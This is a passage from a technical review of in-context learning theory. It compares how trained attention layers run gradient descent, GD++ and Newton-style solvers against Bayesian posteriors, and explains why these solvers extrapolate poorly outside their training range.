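Task shifts are also less harmless than the long-context formula suggests. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian but the training tasks have covariance C, so that w varies more in some directions than in others. The best preconditioner is then

A = C [(1 + 1/n) C + ((tr C + σ²)/n) I]⁻¹,

which takes large steps in directions where the training tasks varied a lot and small steps where they varied little. If they never varied in some direction, the step there is zero, and no number of test examples will change that.

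*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case in which all training tasks lie in one r-dimensional subspace and the test tasks come from a subspace tilted by an angle θ. With unlimited examples the error is r sin²θ + σ², because the layer projects each test task onto the training subspace and loses the rest. The posterior makes the same prediction, because a Bayesian who is certain that w lies in the training subspace will pick the best-fitting vector inside it, which is the same projection. So a layer can agree with the posterior on tasks that the prior rules out.

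The agreement ends when the training tasks come from two subspaces at right angles, with each task lying entirely in one or the other. A test task that mixes the two still has probability zero under the prior. Kwon and colleagues prove that the layer's error on every such mixture nonetheless approaches the noise variance as the contexts get longer. This happens because A depends on the training tasks only through their covariance, which covers the whole span of the two subspaces.

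By contrast, with a little noise and many examples, the Bayes posterior concentrates on whichever subspace fits better and projects the task onto it. For five-dimensional subspaces and a task tilted by 30 degrees from the nearer one, this leaves an error of about 1.25 out of a label variance of 5, however many examples there are. With 200 examples in both the training and test contexts, the layer's error is about 0.26 at every angle, and it keeps falling as both contexts get longer. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, a small GPT-2 model showed the same contrast between training on one subspace and on two.

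Most real cases lie between full coverage and none. Letey and colleagues give an exact formula for the error in the limit of high dimension, for any covariances of the training and test tasks. Part of the error depends on how well the test tasks line up with the directions that were common in training. One of their experiments used 120 dimensions and contexts of 240 examples, with training-task variance falling evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest. With these values, the formula for A implies that a layer with unlimited training data recovers about 79% of a task vector in the strongest direction and only 3% in the weakest. They also found that training on more distinct tasks always reduced the error for well-aligned test tasks but could increase it for poorly aligned ones.

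The inputs can also have a weak direction, and the failure is then far more severe. Kwon and colleagues analyzed, in theory, a layer trained on inputs that lie almost entirely in one subspace, with a small variance ε in every other direction. The preconditioner divides by the training variance, so it multiplies any input component in those other directions by about 1/ε. When the test inputs tilt out of the subspace, the error grows as 1/ε².

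Finally, the layer's parameters stay fitted to the context length used in training. Zhang and colleagues show that as test contexts get longer, the error falls only to a floor that depends on the training length. Wu and colleagues compare the layer with ridge regression on shorter test contexts, when the noise is at least comparable in size to the signal. If the input variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the test contexts are a hundredth as long as the training ones, the layer's error above the noise is about ten times that of ridge regression, up to constant factors.

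### Three priors and one layer

A one-dimensional example shows how much of the prior the layer discards. Each context has ten examples with standard Gaussian inputs and noise of variance 0.25. The task is a single slope w, drawn from one of three priors, all symmetric about zero with variance 1:

- w is −1 or +1 with equal probability.
- w is uniform between −√3 and √3.
- w is a standard Gaussian.

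By the symmetry argument, the best layer estimates the slope as a·m, where m is the mean of the products xᵢyᵢ and a is a fixed number. The expected squared error E[(w − am)²] is smallest at

a = E[wm] / E[m²].

Since m equals w times the mean of the xᵢ², plus the mean of the xᵢεᵢ, the numerator is E[w²] = 1. In the denominator, the mean of ten squared standard Gaussians has an expected square of 1 + 2/10, and the noise adds 0.25/10. So

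a = 1/(1 + 2/10 + 0.25/10) = 1/1.225 ≈ 0.816.

The calculation used only the prior's mean, variance and symmetry, so training on any of the three priors produces the same layer. With an asymmetric prior, the squared labels could carry useful information.

On a test task with w = 5, where the squared inputs in the context average 1 and the label noise happens to cancel, the layer's estimate is 0.816 × 5, or about 4.1. The posterior mean depends heavily on the prior. Under the two-point prior it is 1, as in the earlier example with these two tasks. Under the uniform prior it is 1.72, just below the upper limit of √3 ≈ 1.73. Under the Gaussian prior it is the ridge regression estimate, 5 × 40/41, or about 4.9.

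In the second test, w is 1 and the inputs are three times larger. The squared inputs now average 9, so the layer's estimate is 0.816 × 9, or about 7.3. All three posterior means are close to 1, because noise affects the slope estimate less when the inputs are larger.

| Estimate of the slope | w = 5 | w = 1, inputs tripled | Mean squared error in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained layer, any of the three priors | 4.1 | 7.3 | 0.18 |
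| Posterior, w = ±1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | below 0.001 |
| Posterior, uniform prior | 1.72 | 1.0 | about 0.03 |
| Posterior, Gaussian prior | 4.9 | 1.0 | about 0.03 |

The posterior predicts the layer's output poorly in most of these cases. If the training tasks were −1 and +1, the posterior gives a slope of 1 for the first test, but the layer returns 4.1, which is far from any slope it met in training and much closer to the true one. In the second test, the posterior identifies the task correctly but does not match the layer's output, whichever prior was used. The posterior comes near the layer's output only for the Gaussian prior with w = 5, and even there the layer's estimate is about a sixth lower. Longer test contexts would not remove this difference, because with unlimited examples the layer's estimate settles at 0.816w, while the posterior mean under the Gaussian prior converges to w.

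### The gap is already there in training

The last column of the table shows why this case is limited as evidence. On ordinary contexts from the training distribution, the layer's squared error is about six times the posterior's for the uniform and Gaussian priors, and hundreds of times larger for the two-point prior. A researcher who compared the two on fresh training contexts would see that they differ without an off-prior test.

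The size of the gap depends on the noise. Wu and colleagues state that the layer is not the Bayes optimal estimator, but they prove that its error is within a constant factor of the optimum when the noise is at least comparable to the signal and the context has the same length as in training. In the one-dimensional example, when the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 4, the layer's error is 0.375 and the Gaussian posterior's is 0.315. An accurate inverse of XᵀX helps less with so much noise, so a single step does nearly as well.

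One layer is not enough for the low-noise problems in which researchers first noticed the resemblance to least squares. With 20 dimensions and 40 noiseless examples, the best single layer leaves 34% of the label variance unexplained, whereas the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues left 0.06%. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the gradient-step construction but warns against using it to explain in-context learning in practical transformers, because they violate its assumptions, for example by using softmax.

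The single layer supports the strong thesis, because its short procedure correctly predicts behaviour on tasks and inputs far outside training. But the architecture allows hardly any other procedure, and this one fits the training distribution visibly worse than Bayes' rule does, so the posterior was never a plausible description of the layer. A network with enough layers to match the posterior closely in training is a harder test, because both descriptions then fit its training behaviour equally well.

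## Deeper models and their iterative solvers

A network with several layers can apply a correction repeatedly to approximate the posterior on training contexts. For noiseless linear tasks with at least as many examples as dimensions, the posterior mean is the OLS solution. Repeated gradient descent, a variant called GD++ and Newton's iteration all converge to that solution, so a network's final predictions on ordinary contexts are weak evidence of which one it runs. Researchers have therefore studied how the error falls from layer to layer, the trained weights and, less often, contexts outside the training distribution.

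Papers on this question make different kinds of claims. An expressivity result shows that some weights implement an algorithm, but it is not evidence that any trained network has those weights. A proof about training shows that gradient-based training reaches such weights, usually in a simplified model. An experiment shows what particular trained networks did.

### Gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's iteration

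All three solvers depend on the matrix S = XᵀX/n. Its eigenvalues, called curvatures, measure how sharply the squared error bends in different directions. In a long context of standard Gaussian inputs, every curvature is close to 1. Doubling every input value multiplies every curvature by four.

Gradient descent repeats the step

ŵ ← ŵ + η(Xᵀy/n − Sŵ).

Without noise, Xᵀy/n equals Sw, so each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The error in that direction grows if ηλ is above 2 and hardly shrinks if ηλ is near zero. The number of steps needed is roughly proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A stack of linear attention layers can take one such step per layer.

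GD++ is the name that von Oswald and colleagues gave to a variant that also changes the inputs. Along with the gradient step, each layer replaces every input, including the query, by

x ← (I − γXᵀX)x.

This turns an eigenvalue μ of XᵀX into μ(1 − γμ)². For contexts of 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 tasks, and a trained model's weights gave γ = 0.099. One transformation then leaves the smallest eigenvalue almost unchanged, at 0.095, and brings all the others below 1.5. The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from about 80 to about 16, so the next gradient step can make progress in all directions.

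Newton's iteration, or the Newton–Schulz method, approximates the inverse of S by a matrix M. It improves M by

M ← 2M − MSM

and estimates the weights as ŵ = MXᵀy/n. The usual starting point is M = αS for some small number α. In a direction where S has curvature λ and M has the value m, the fraction of w still missing is r = 1 − λm. One iteration turns this into 1 − 2λm + λ²m², which is r². A missing fraction of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004. The number of iterations needed grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. Methods that use curvature in this way are second-order methods, whereas gradient descent is a first-order method.

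Newton's iteration converges only if the starting fraction is between −1 and 1, so αλ² must be below 2 in every direction. Gradient descent likewise needs a suitable η, and GD++ needs a suitable η and γ. How a network gets these numbers matters a great deal outside the training distribution.

### GD++ in stacks of linear attention

Von Oswald and colleagues trained stacks of linear attention layers on the same ten-dimensional, noiseless tasks as their single layer. The simplest stack applied one layer twice with the same weights. It did better than two steps of gradient descent, and its predictions moved away from those of gradient descent during training. GD++ with one tuned η and one tuned γ matched this stack almost perfectly. The weights matched too, since averaging the trained weights with constructed GD++ weights, after a correction for scale, gave a model that behaved the same way.

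A five-layer model with separate weights for each layer reached a loss near zero. To match it, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune ten constants, an η and a γ for each layer. The predictions then agreed closely, but averaging the weights raised the loss, so the evidence from the weights is weaker here than for the repeated layer. Ten repetitions of one shared layer did worse than the five separate layers, which shows that the network gains from constants tuned to each step.

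Von Oswald and colleagues tested these models on the same rescaled data and new input distributions as the single layer. The two-layer model and GD++ had nearly the same loss on all of them. The deeper models with separate layers matched GD++ less closely far from the training range. In models with more than two layers, all values were clipped to between −10 and 10 after every step, in both the trained network and the comparison algorithm. This caps both losses, so the agreement at extreme scales is partly a result of the clipping. The two-layer result is better evidence that GD++ predicts extrapolation because it involved no clipping.

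The trained value of γ fell as the context grew, from 0.179 for 10 examples to 0.099 for 25, 0.056 for 50 and 0.029 for 100. XᵀX is a sum over examples, so its eigenvalues grow with the context and γ has to shrink. Training fits γ to the context lengths used in training, and γ then stays fixed even if the network later receives a different number of examples.

### Predictors that change with depth and noise

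*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) measured how far trained transformers' predictions were from those of several textbook predictors. The shallowest models were closest to gradient descent, somewhat deeper ones to ridge regression, and the deepest to OLS. With noisy labels, the closest predictor was ridge regression with the penalty that suits the noise level, which is the posterior mean.

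A single iterative solver, stopped before it converges, could produce the shift with depth, which may look like a switch between three algorithms. Gradient descent corrects high-curvature directions first. If it stops early, it leaves the low-curvature directions shrunk towards zero, much as ridge regression does, and after enough steps it reaches OLS. The shift with noise supports the Bayesian description on training contexts, but it doesn't show how the network computes the posterior mean.

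Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a chosen quantity from a layer's internal state. Nonlinear probes recovered both the vector Xᵀy and the least-squares weights from the later layers. This is consistent with a network that estimates w explicitly, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent, Newton's iteration and a direct solution all use Xᵀy and end near the least-squares weights. A successful probe also doesn't show that subsequent layers use the recovered quantity.

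Akyürek and colleagues also gave an expressivity result. They showed that a transformer can copy, multiply and add entries of its internal state, and combined these operations into gradient descent and an exact ridge regression solver. Their construction uses several layers for each gradient step, whereas that of von Oswald and colleagues uses one.

### Newton's rate in a GPT-2-style transformer

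Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied how fast the error falls across the layers of a standard softmax transformer. They used the 12-layer architecture and noiseless tasks of Garg and colleagues. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout on that layer's output. For each layer and solver, they then recorded the number of solver steps that produced errors most similar to the layer's, measured by cosine similarity.

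Layer 3 matched Newton's iteration best after 2 iterations, layer 5 after 8, layer 7 after 14 and layer 9 after 20, a steady three iterations per layer, with similarities rising from about 0.93 to 0.99. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match each further layer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The two solvers differed much less in their similarity to the last layer, which was 0.994 for Newton's iteration and 0.987 for gradient descent with more than a thousand steps. The evidence against gradient descent therefore comes almost entirely from the rate of progress across layers.

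A second, harder experiment set half the eigenvalues of the input covariance to 100 and half to 1, in directions drawn afresh for every context, so no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for ordinary inputs. This is good evidence that the network adapts to the curvature of each context. But Fu and colleagues trained and tested on the same ill-conditioned distribution, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the conditioning changes after training.

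BFGS, another second-order method, also matched the transformer steadily from layer 6 to layer 11, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. Conjugate gradient and a limited-memory version of BFGS converged more slowly than the transformer. Unlike the transformer, an LSTM trained on the same tasks did not improve its predictions from layer to layer, and its errors were closest to those of an online method that takes one gradient step per new example.

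Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations exactly. Their construction uses ReLU attention over the whole context and does one iteration per layer, while the trained network uses causal softmax attention and progressed at a rate of three iterations per layer. The theorem makes Newton's iteration a possible explanation, but the trained network must be doing something different from the construction.

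The theorem and the algorithm used for comparison also set α differently. The algorithm computes α from the largest eigenvalue of S in each context, while the theorem uses a number in the value matrices that is the same for every context. The theorem shows that the network carries out the Newton updates from that starting point for any examples, but those updates may diverge.

### One update rule under three constraints

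Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, give the most detailed reading of trained weights. Their task is to fill in the missing block of a four-block matrix, where A holds the example inputs, B their labels, C the query inputs and D the missing answers. With one query and one label per example, this is ordinary in-context regression. They trained linear attention models on 20-by-20 matrices with a rank of about 10 and a condition number of around 1,000, and added slight noise to half of the matrices.

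The training ran under three conditions. In one, attention had no restrictions. In another, a narrow attention layer could use only a five-dimensional compression of the data. In the third, the examples were spread over several simulated machines, and each attention head could compute only with the examples on one of them. Lutz and colleagues then simplified the trained weights by dropping small entries and rounding the rest to a few shared values. In the unrestricted case, one head per layer was enough, and three numbers per layer described its weights. The same rule emerged in all three cases:

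- A ← A − ηρ AAᵀA
- B ← B − ηρ BAᵀA
- C ← C − γρ AAᵀC
- D ← D − γρ BAᵀC

Here ρ is 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. The trained weights gave η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9. The compressed version applied the rule to a random-looking projection of the data. In the distributed version, each machine updated its own A and B, and the machines shared only their updates to C and D.

For a single label and query, this is the rule von Oswald and colleagues called GD++. Lutz and colleagues prefer to view it as a relative of Newton–Schulz, because the update of A brings its singular values closer together and, with suitable constants and rescaling, is exactly a Newton–Schulz step. They prove that the rule converges at a second-order rate and that the number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the condition number. This largely reconciles the earlier findings. Fu and colleagues ruled out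 plain gradient descent, but GD++ has the fast convergence they found, and they mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent reaches second-order rates.

The extracted rule reproduced the unrestricted model's internal states with a mean squared difference of at most about 0.0005 per entry. This difference is small, but the transformer's own prediction error was only about 0.001, so the rule doesn't capture everything that affects accuracy.

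A more serious discrepancy is that the written algorithm computes ρ from the norm of the current A, whereas the trained network can't, because η, γ and ρ enter only through fixed weights. Lutz and colleagues found that these weights fit the largest norm in a typical training batch of 1,024 matrices. They also saw occasional spikes in the training loss, which they attribute to the solver failing to converge on matrices with unusually large norms. If the network recomputed ρ for each matrix, large norms would not prevent convergence.

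The learned constants would work poorly in the written algorithm. With η = 1 and ρ computed from the matrix itself, the first update sets the largest singular value of A to zero, and later updates cannot correct the prediction in that direction. The convergence proof uses η = 1/3, so the theorem applies to a modified version of the rule. The trained network still works because most matrices have norms well below the value its weights are tuned for.

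### How solvers that agree in training come apart

Suppose all training contexts have curvatures close to 1 and no noise. One network takes five gradient steps with step size 0.5, and another runs five Newton iterations from M = 0.5S. In training, the gradient steps leave a fraction (1 − 0.5)⁵ ≈ 0.03 of the error, and the Newton iterations leave practically none. Their predictions differ by about 3%, so the squared difference is about a thousandth of the label variance.

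Multiplying all the inputs by about 2.2 raises every curvature to 5. Each gradient step then multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so after five steps the error is 7.6 times its initial size. Newton's iteration starts with a missing fraction of 1 − 0.5 × 5² = −11.5, which five squarings turn into about 10³⁴.

With inputs about a third of their usual size, every curvature is 0.1. Gradient descent leaves 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 of the error. Newton's iteration starts with 0.995 of the error and still has 0.85 at the end, so it is slower here.

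Both networks could instead compute their constants from the context, using a step size of 0.5/λ and a starting matrix of 0.5S/λ², where λ is the largest curvature in the context. In training, where λ = 1, these solvers would be indistinguishable from the originals. Unlike the originals, they would stay equally accurate when all curvatures are multiplied by the same factor.

| Fraction of the error left | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 5 |
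|---|---|---|---|
| Five gradient steps, step size 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| Five Newton iterations from 0.5S | 0.85 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10³⁴ |
| Five gradient steps, step size 0.5/λ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Five Newton iterations from 0.5S/λ² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Posterior mean without noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On rescaled inputs, whether the network stores a constant in its weights or computes it each time matters more than whether it runs a first-order or a second-order method. Gradient descent with a computed step size handles curvature 5 easily, while Newton's iteration with a stored starting scale fails completely. Saying that the network runs Newton's iteration is thus too vague to predict extrapolation, because the answer could be nearly perfect or off by 10³⁴.

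With stored constants, a better solver can extrapolate worse. Each of these solvers multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by a polynomial in λ, and training makes this polynomial small over the curvatures that occur in training. The polynomial has degree 5 after five gradient steps and degree 64 after five Newton iterations from αS. The higher degree allows a closer fit within the training range, but the polynomial then grows much faster beyond it.

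Recomputing the scale doesn't help if a context has curvatures of both 1 and 0.1, because the largest is still 1 and the constants keep their training values. To reduce the error in the weaker direction to 3%, gradient descent needs about 70 steps and Newton's iteration needs 10. If the weaker curvature is 0.01, they need about 700 and 17. The order of the method matters a great deal here, and a network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to run enough steps.

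The transformer of Garg and colleagues, whose design Fu and colleagues reused, shows that a real network may match neither extreme. When the inputs were tripled, which multiplies every curvature by nine, its error was about 6% of the label variance. A Newton iteration with a stored scale would have an enormous error on these inputs. One with a computed scale would keep the same relative accuracy as in training, where the relative error was about a hundred times smaller.

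### Which input covariances are safe for a taught solver

A network can also iterate by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much as language models do in chain-of-thought reasoning. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies this with one layer of linear attention, which has to output the weight vector w itself. The layer appends its current estimate to the context and runs again, producing k intermediate estimates before the final one.

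Unlike the models of von Oswald, Fu and Lutz, this one learns gradient descent from demonstrations. During training, it is given the intermediate estimates that true gradient descent with step size η would produce, and must predict the next one. The results therefore show whether a network that has learned the steps can carry them out alone, including on inputs that weren't in its training data, but they don't show that transformers discover gradient descent by themselves.

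Huang and colleagues first show that, with intermediate steps, suitable weights let a layer run gradient descent for as long as needed. A number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the dimension makes the error very small. Without intermediate steps, the best layer of the same kind is again limited to a single gradient step.

They then prove that training reaches approximately these weights with infinitely small steps, unlimited data and a particular form of starting weights. They also ran experiments using ordinary training from random starting weights, with 10 dimensions, 20 examples and η = 0.4. The trained weights had the predicted pattern, and the error fell as the number of intermediate steps rose from 10 to 40.

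Their theorem on new inputs allows the test covariance to differ from the identity used in training. The trained model still recovers w accurately if every eigenvalue λ of the new covariance satisfies

δ/η ≤ λ ≤ (2 − δ)/η

for some fixed δ > 0, with somewhat more examples than dimensions and enough steps. This range has a simple explanation. It is the condition that |1 − ηλ| is at most 1 − δ, so that each gradient step reduces the error in every direction by at least the fraction δ.

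With η = 0.5, the upper limit is just below 4, so a curvature of 5 is outside the range and the error grows, as calculated above. With δ = 0.05, a curvature of 0.1 is within the range, but five steps still leave 77% of the error. The model can take more steps than it did in training, and about 70 reduce the error to 3%. The posterior mean is exact for any covariance that lets the examples determine w, so only the algorithm and its stored step size predict where this model fails.

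The proof also has to address errors that could accumulate when the model works alone, because it then builds on its own slightly wrong estimates instead of the correct ones it gets in training. Huang and colleagues prove that these errors stay bounded in the safe range, because each step shrinks old errors while adding a small new one.

They used the same techniques to study the training of looped transformers, which pass their state through one layer repeatedly without outputting intermediate steps. For standard Gaussian inputs, they prove that gradient-based training of a simplified loop can reach a much smaller error than a single gradient step allows. Ahn and colleagues had earlier analysed the minima and other stationary points of the loss for multi-layer models, but did not prove that training finds them.

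### Normalisation that depends on the context

Softmax attention divides by a sum over the examples, so it computes at least one scale from the context. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) shows how this can help in classification. In its tasks, each label is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane the input lies on. The model must output a vector θ perpendicular to the plane.

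Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, so that θ classifies example i correctly when θ·zᵢ is positive. The loss on the context is the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ). If one divides the downhill gradient by the loss, the result is

Σ pᵢzᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ).

The weights pᵢ are a softmax, so an attention layer can compute this normalised step exactly. The examples that θ currently gets most wrong receive the largest weights. Because the weights sum to one, no step can be longer than the step size times the length of the longest input. An ordinary gradient step on the same loss has no such limit, since the exponential for a badly misclassified example can be enormous.

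Zhang and Cao show that L softmax layers can perform L of these steps exactly. As the number of layers grows, the direction of θ approaches the maximum-margin solution, the plane farthest from the nearest example on either side. If all directions are equally likely in training, the posterior gives equal weight to every direction that classifies the examples correctly, and its mean generally differs from the maximum-margin direction.

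Zhang and Cao's proof about training covers a single layer that imitates one step of gradient descent. Training converges to a unique solution, which performs the normalised step even though the teacher used the ordinary one. They then apply the trained layer repeatedly and prove that, under mild conditions on the number of repetitions, the error on data outside the training distribution is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds with high probability for any given input, not just on average. As with the repeated layer of von Oswald and colleagues, the layer is repeated only after training, so the theorem doesn't show that a deep softmax network would find this solution when all its layers train together.

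Normalisation also matters when the context gets longer. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) studies prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on synthetic data to output a probability distribution for the query's label. TabPFNv2, one such network for tabular data, was trained on at most 2,048 examples but remains competitive with 10,000. The paper analyses this ability on Gaussian-process regression, where the unknown function is a random smooth curve or surface and a kernel κ(x, x′) specifies how strongly its values at two inputs are related.

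The posterior is a normal distribution with a known mean and variance. Both require the inverse of G + σ²I, where G is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the examples. Kang and colleagues construct attention layers that approach both quantities by Richardson iteration, which is a form of gradient descent for such equations, and small additional layers that turn the mean and variance into probabilities for a set of intervals. The error from the attention layers falls exponentially with depth. This is again an expressivity result, and it holds only if the step size is below

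2/(λ₁ + σ²),

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G.

This limit on the step size gets smaller as examples are added. The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is at least the average row sum of G. If each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.3 on average with the others, λ₁ is at least 30.7 for 100 examples and at least 300.7 for 1,000. The step size must then be below about 0.065 for 100 examples and 0.0067 for 1,000. A network that stores a step size near the first limit will diverge on the longer context unless its attention divides by something that grows with the number of examples. The trained γ of von Oswald and colleagues has the same weakness, since the value learned with 10 examples, 0.179, would make the largest inputs grow instead of shrink in some contexts of 100.

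Kang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this analysis. Trained networks without attention normalisation failed at context lengths outside the training range, while normalised networks remained stable. More layers and a wider range of training lengths improved accuracy on long contexts, but the solver's error still grew with length. In a test on Sacramento house prices, a trained network's predictions closely followed those of an exact Gaussian process, except in areas with no nearby sales.

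A stable solver can still converge to the wrong answer. In Richardson iteration, the noise variance σ² enters through a separate term that shrinks the current estimate at every step. If attention averages over the n examples but the strength of this shrinkage is fixed in the weights, the iteration converges to the posterior for a noise variance of σ²n/n₀, where n₀ is the training length. Cannella and colleagues found the same kind of fractional posterior in their networks. A network trained on many lengths could learn to correct for this, but only if it can determine the number of examples in the context.

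## How the number of training tasks decides between recall and ridge regression

When the training prior is a finite list of tasks, the network can differ from the posterior in another way. If the list is long enough, transformers behave as if tasks were not limited to it and run something close to ridge regression, even though the exact posterior would give a lower training loss.

### Recall and regression on the same context

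Suppose every training context uses one of M weight vectors w₁, …, w_M, all equally likely. The posterior mean is then dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error:

ŵ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ, where pⱼ = exp(−‖y − Xwⱼ‖²/(2σ²)) / Σₖ exp(−‖y − Xwₖ‖²/(2σ²)).

dMMSE averages the listed vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. With enough examples, one vector gets nearly all the weight, so dMMSE amounts to identifying the task and recalling its vector. Ridge regression with penalty σ² does not use the list. It is the posterior mean under the standard Gaussian from which experimenters usually draw the list, so whether it counts as Bayesian depends on whether the prior is that Gaussian or the list itself.

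The two predictors differ most on a task that is not on the list. Take eight dimensions, noise of variance 0.25 and a context of 15 examples. A rough calculation gives these squared errors, leaving out the noise in the query's label:

| | Task on the list | New task from the same Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| dMMSE, 64 tasks | practically 0 | around 5 |
| dMMSE, 32,768 tasks | below 0.05 | around 1 |
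| Ridge regression | 0.27 | 0.27 |

dMMSE does badly on new tasks because it can only return an average of listed vectors, and in eight dimensions even a long list leaves large gaps. With 64 vectors, the nearest one to a new task is typically at a squared distance of about 5. It then fits the 15 examples worse than the true vector by about 15 × 5/(2 × 0.25) = 150 nats, so such a context practically never occurs in training. With 32,768 vectors the difference is still about 30 nats.

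### A threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of the two predictors a transformer follows. They used the dimensions and noise of this example, with sequences of up to 16 examples and a prediction at each one. Their main model was an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer. For each M, they drew a fixed list of M vectors from a standard Gaussian, but drew new inputs and noise for every sequence. Whatever the value of M, they trained the model for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences.

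With up to about 2⁶ = 64 training tasks, the transformer's error was close to dMMSE's. The transformer was nearly optimal on the training tasks but did poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it became less like dMMSE and more like ridge regression, and its predictions on new tasks became much more accurate than dMMSE's.

The change looks gradual when the amount of training is fixed, but it becomes sharper with more training. Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per step. With lists of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression, on both listed and new tasks, even though matching dMMSE would lower the training loss. Doubling the number of steps instead gave the same threshold, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Raventós and colleagues infer that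 with unlimited data per task, the network would switch abruptly from one predictor to the other.

A network trained on more tasks than the threshold doesn't reach the lowest possible training loss. At 2¹⁵ tasks, according to the table, a network that ran ridge regression exactly would have an avoidable squared error of about 0.25 on the last prediction in each sequence, as much as the noise contributes. The avoidable error averaged over the sequence is smaller, because even dMMSE can't identify the training task from only a few examples.

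To test whether the transformer had stored an approximate version of the list, Raventós and colleagues replaced each listed vector with a small Gaussian cloud and computed the posterior mean under that prior. They chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer was still more accurate on new tasks than this blurred version of dMMSE. The researchers also tested tasks on paths between pairs of listed vectors. In the middle of such a path, a transformer trained on 2⁵ tasks did as badly as dMMSE, one trained on 2¹⁰ did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 2¹⁵ did as well as ridge regression.

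The threshold rose only slowly with the dimension, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. For dMMSE to handle new tasks, the number of training tasks would have to grow exponentially with the dimension to cover the space well enough. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all the dimensions tested, while dMMSE moved further from it as the dimension increased.

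Weight decay, which penalises large network parameters, lowered the threshold but made the network approximate ridge regression less accurately. A 4-layer transformer with half the embedding width switched at about 2¹¹·⁵ tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Widening the 8-layer model made no difference. The training prior alone therefore can't predict the switch, since one network can recall its training tasks while another trained on the same tasks approximates ridge regression.

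### Networks that generalise first and memorise later

Below the threshold, a network can behave like ridge regression for part of its training. Researchers call this transient generalisation because the network first learns a rule that works on new tasks, then loses it as it specialises in the training tasks. In the 4-layer model of Raventós and colleagues, the distance to ridge regression fell to a minimum and then rose again. For up to 2¹⁰ training tasks, the number of steps to reach this minimum grew roughly as M to the power 0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled the time. With more tasks, Raventós and colleagues saw no minimum within 2 million steps.

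Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed this process in 2-layer transformers with lists of between 1 and 2¹⁵ tasks. One task was on every list, which let them compare all the networks on the same 512 sequences. They recorded each network's predictions throughout training and looked for the main directions in which they changed. One of the two leading directions corresponded to the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression, although they hadn't supplied either predictor to the analysis. For lists of intermediate length, the path towards dMMSE bent towards ridge regression. The two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation.

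Why would a network learn ridge regression first, when dMMSE has the lower loss? Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the generalising solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one. A special case shows the idea. Write u = Xᵀy/σ², and suppose that all the listed vectors have the same length and that XᵀX is close to a multiple of the identity. The dMMSE weights are then proportional to exp(wⱼ·u), and for small u the estimate expands to

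ŵ = μ + Cu + higher-order terms,

where μ is the mean of the listed vectors and C is their covariance. The first two terms are the average task plus one preconditioned gradient step. They contain nothing that could pick out an individual listed task, so a network that has learned only these terms treats new and listed tasks alike. The later terms depend on finer statistics of the list and pull the estimate towards particular vectors. In the earlier example with the tasks −1 and +1, dMMSE is tanh(u) = u − u³/3 + …. The first term grows without limit, and only the later ones hold the estimate between −1 and +1.

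Turnbull and Simon worked this out for kernel regression, which compares contexts by a fixed measure of similarity and learns no internal features. As the amount of training data grew, their kernel models first learned the mean task, then an approximation of the generalising solution, and finally the individual tasks. Their theory predicted the error curves well wherever they could run the experiment. Transient generalisation therefore doesn't require two competing circuits, since these models showed it without forming any.

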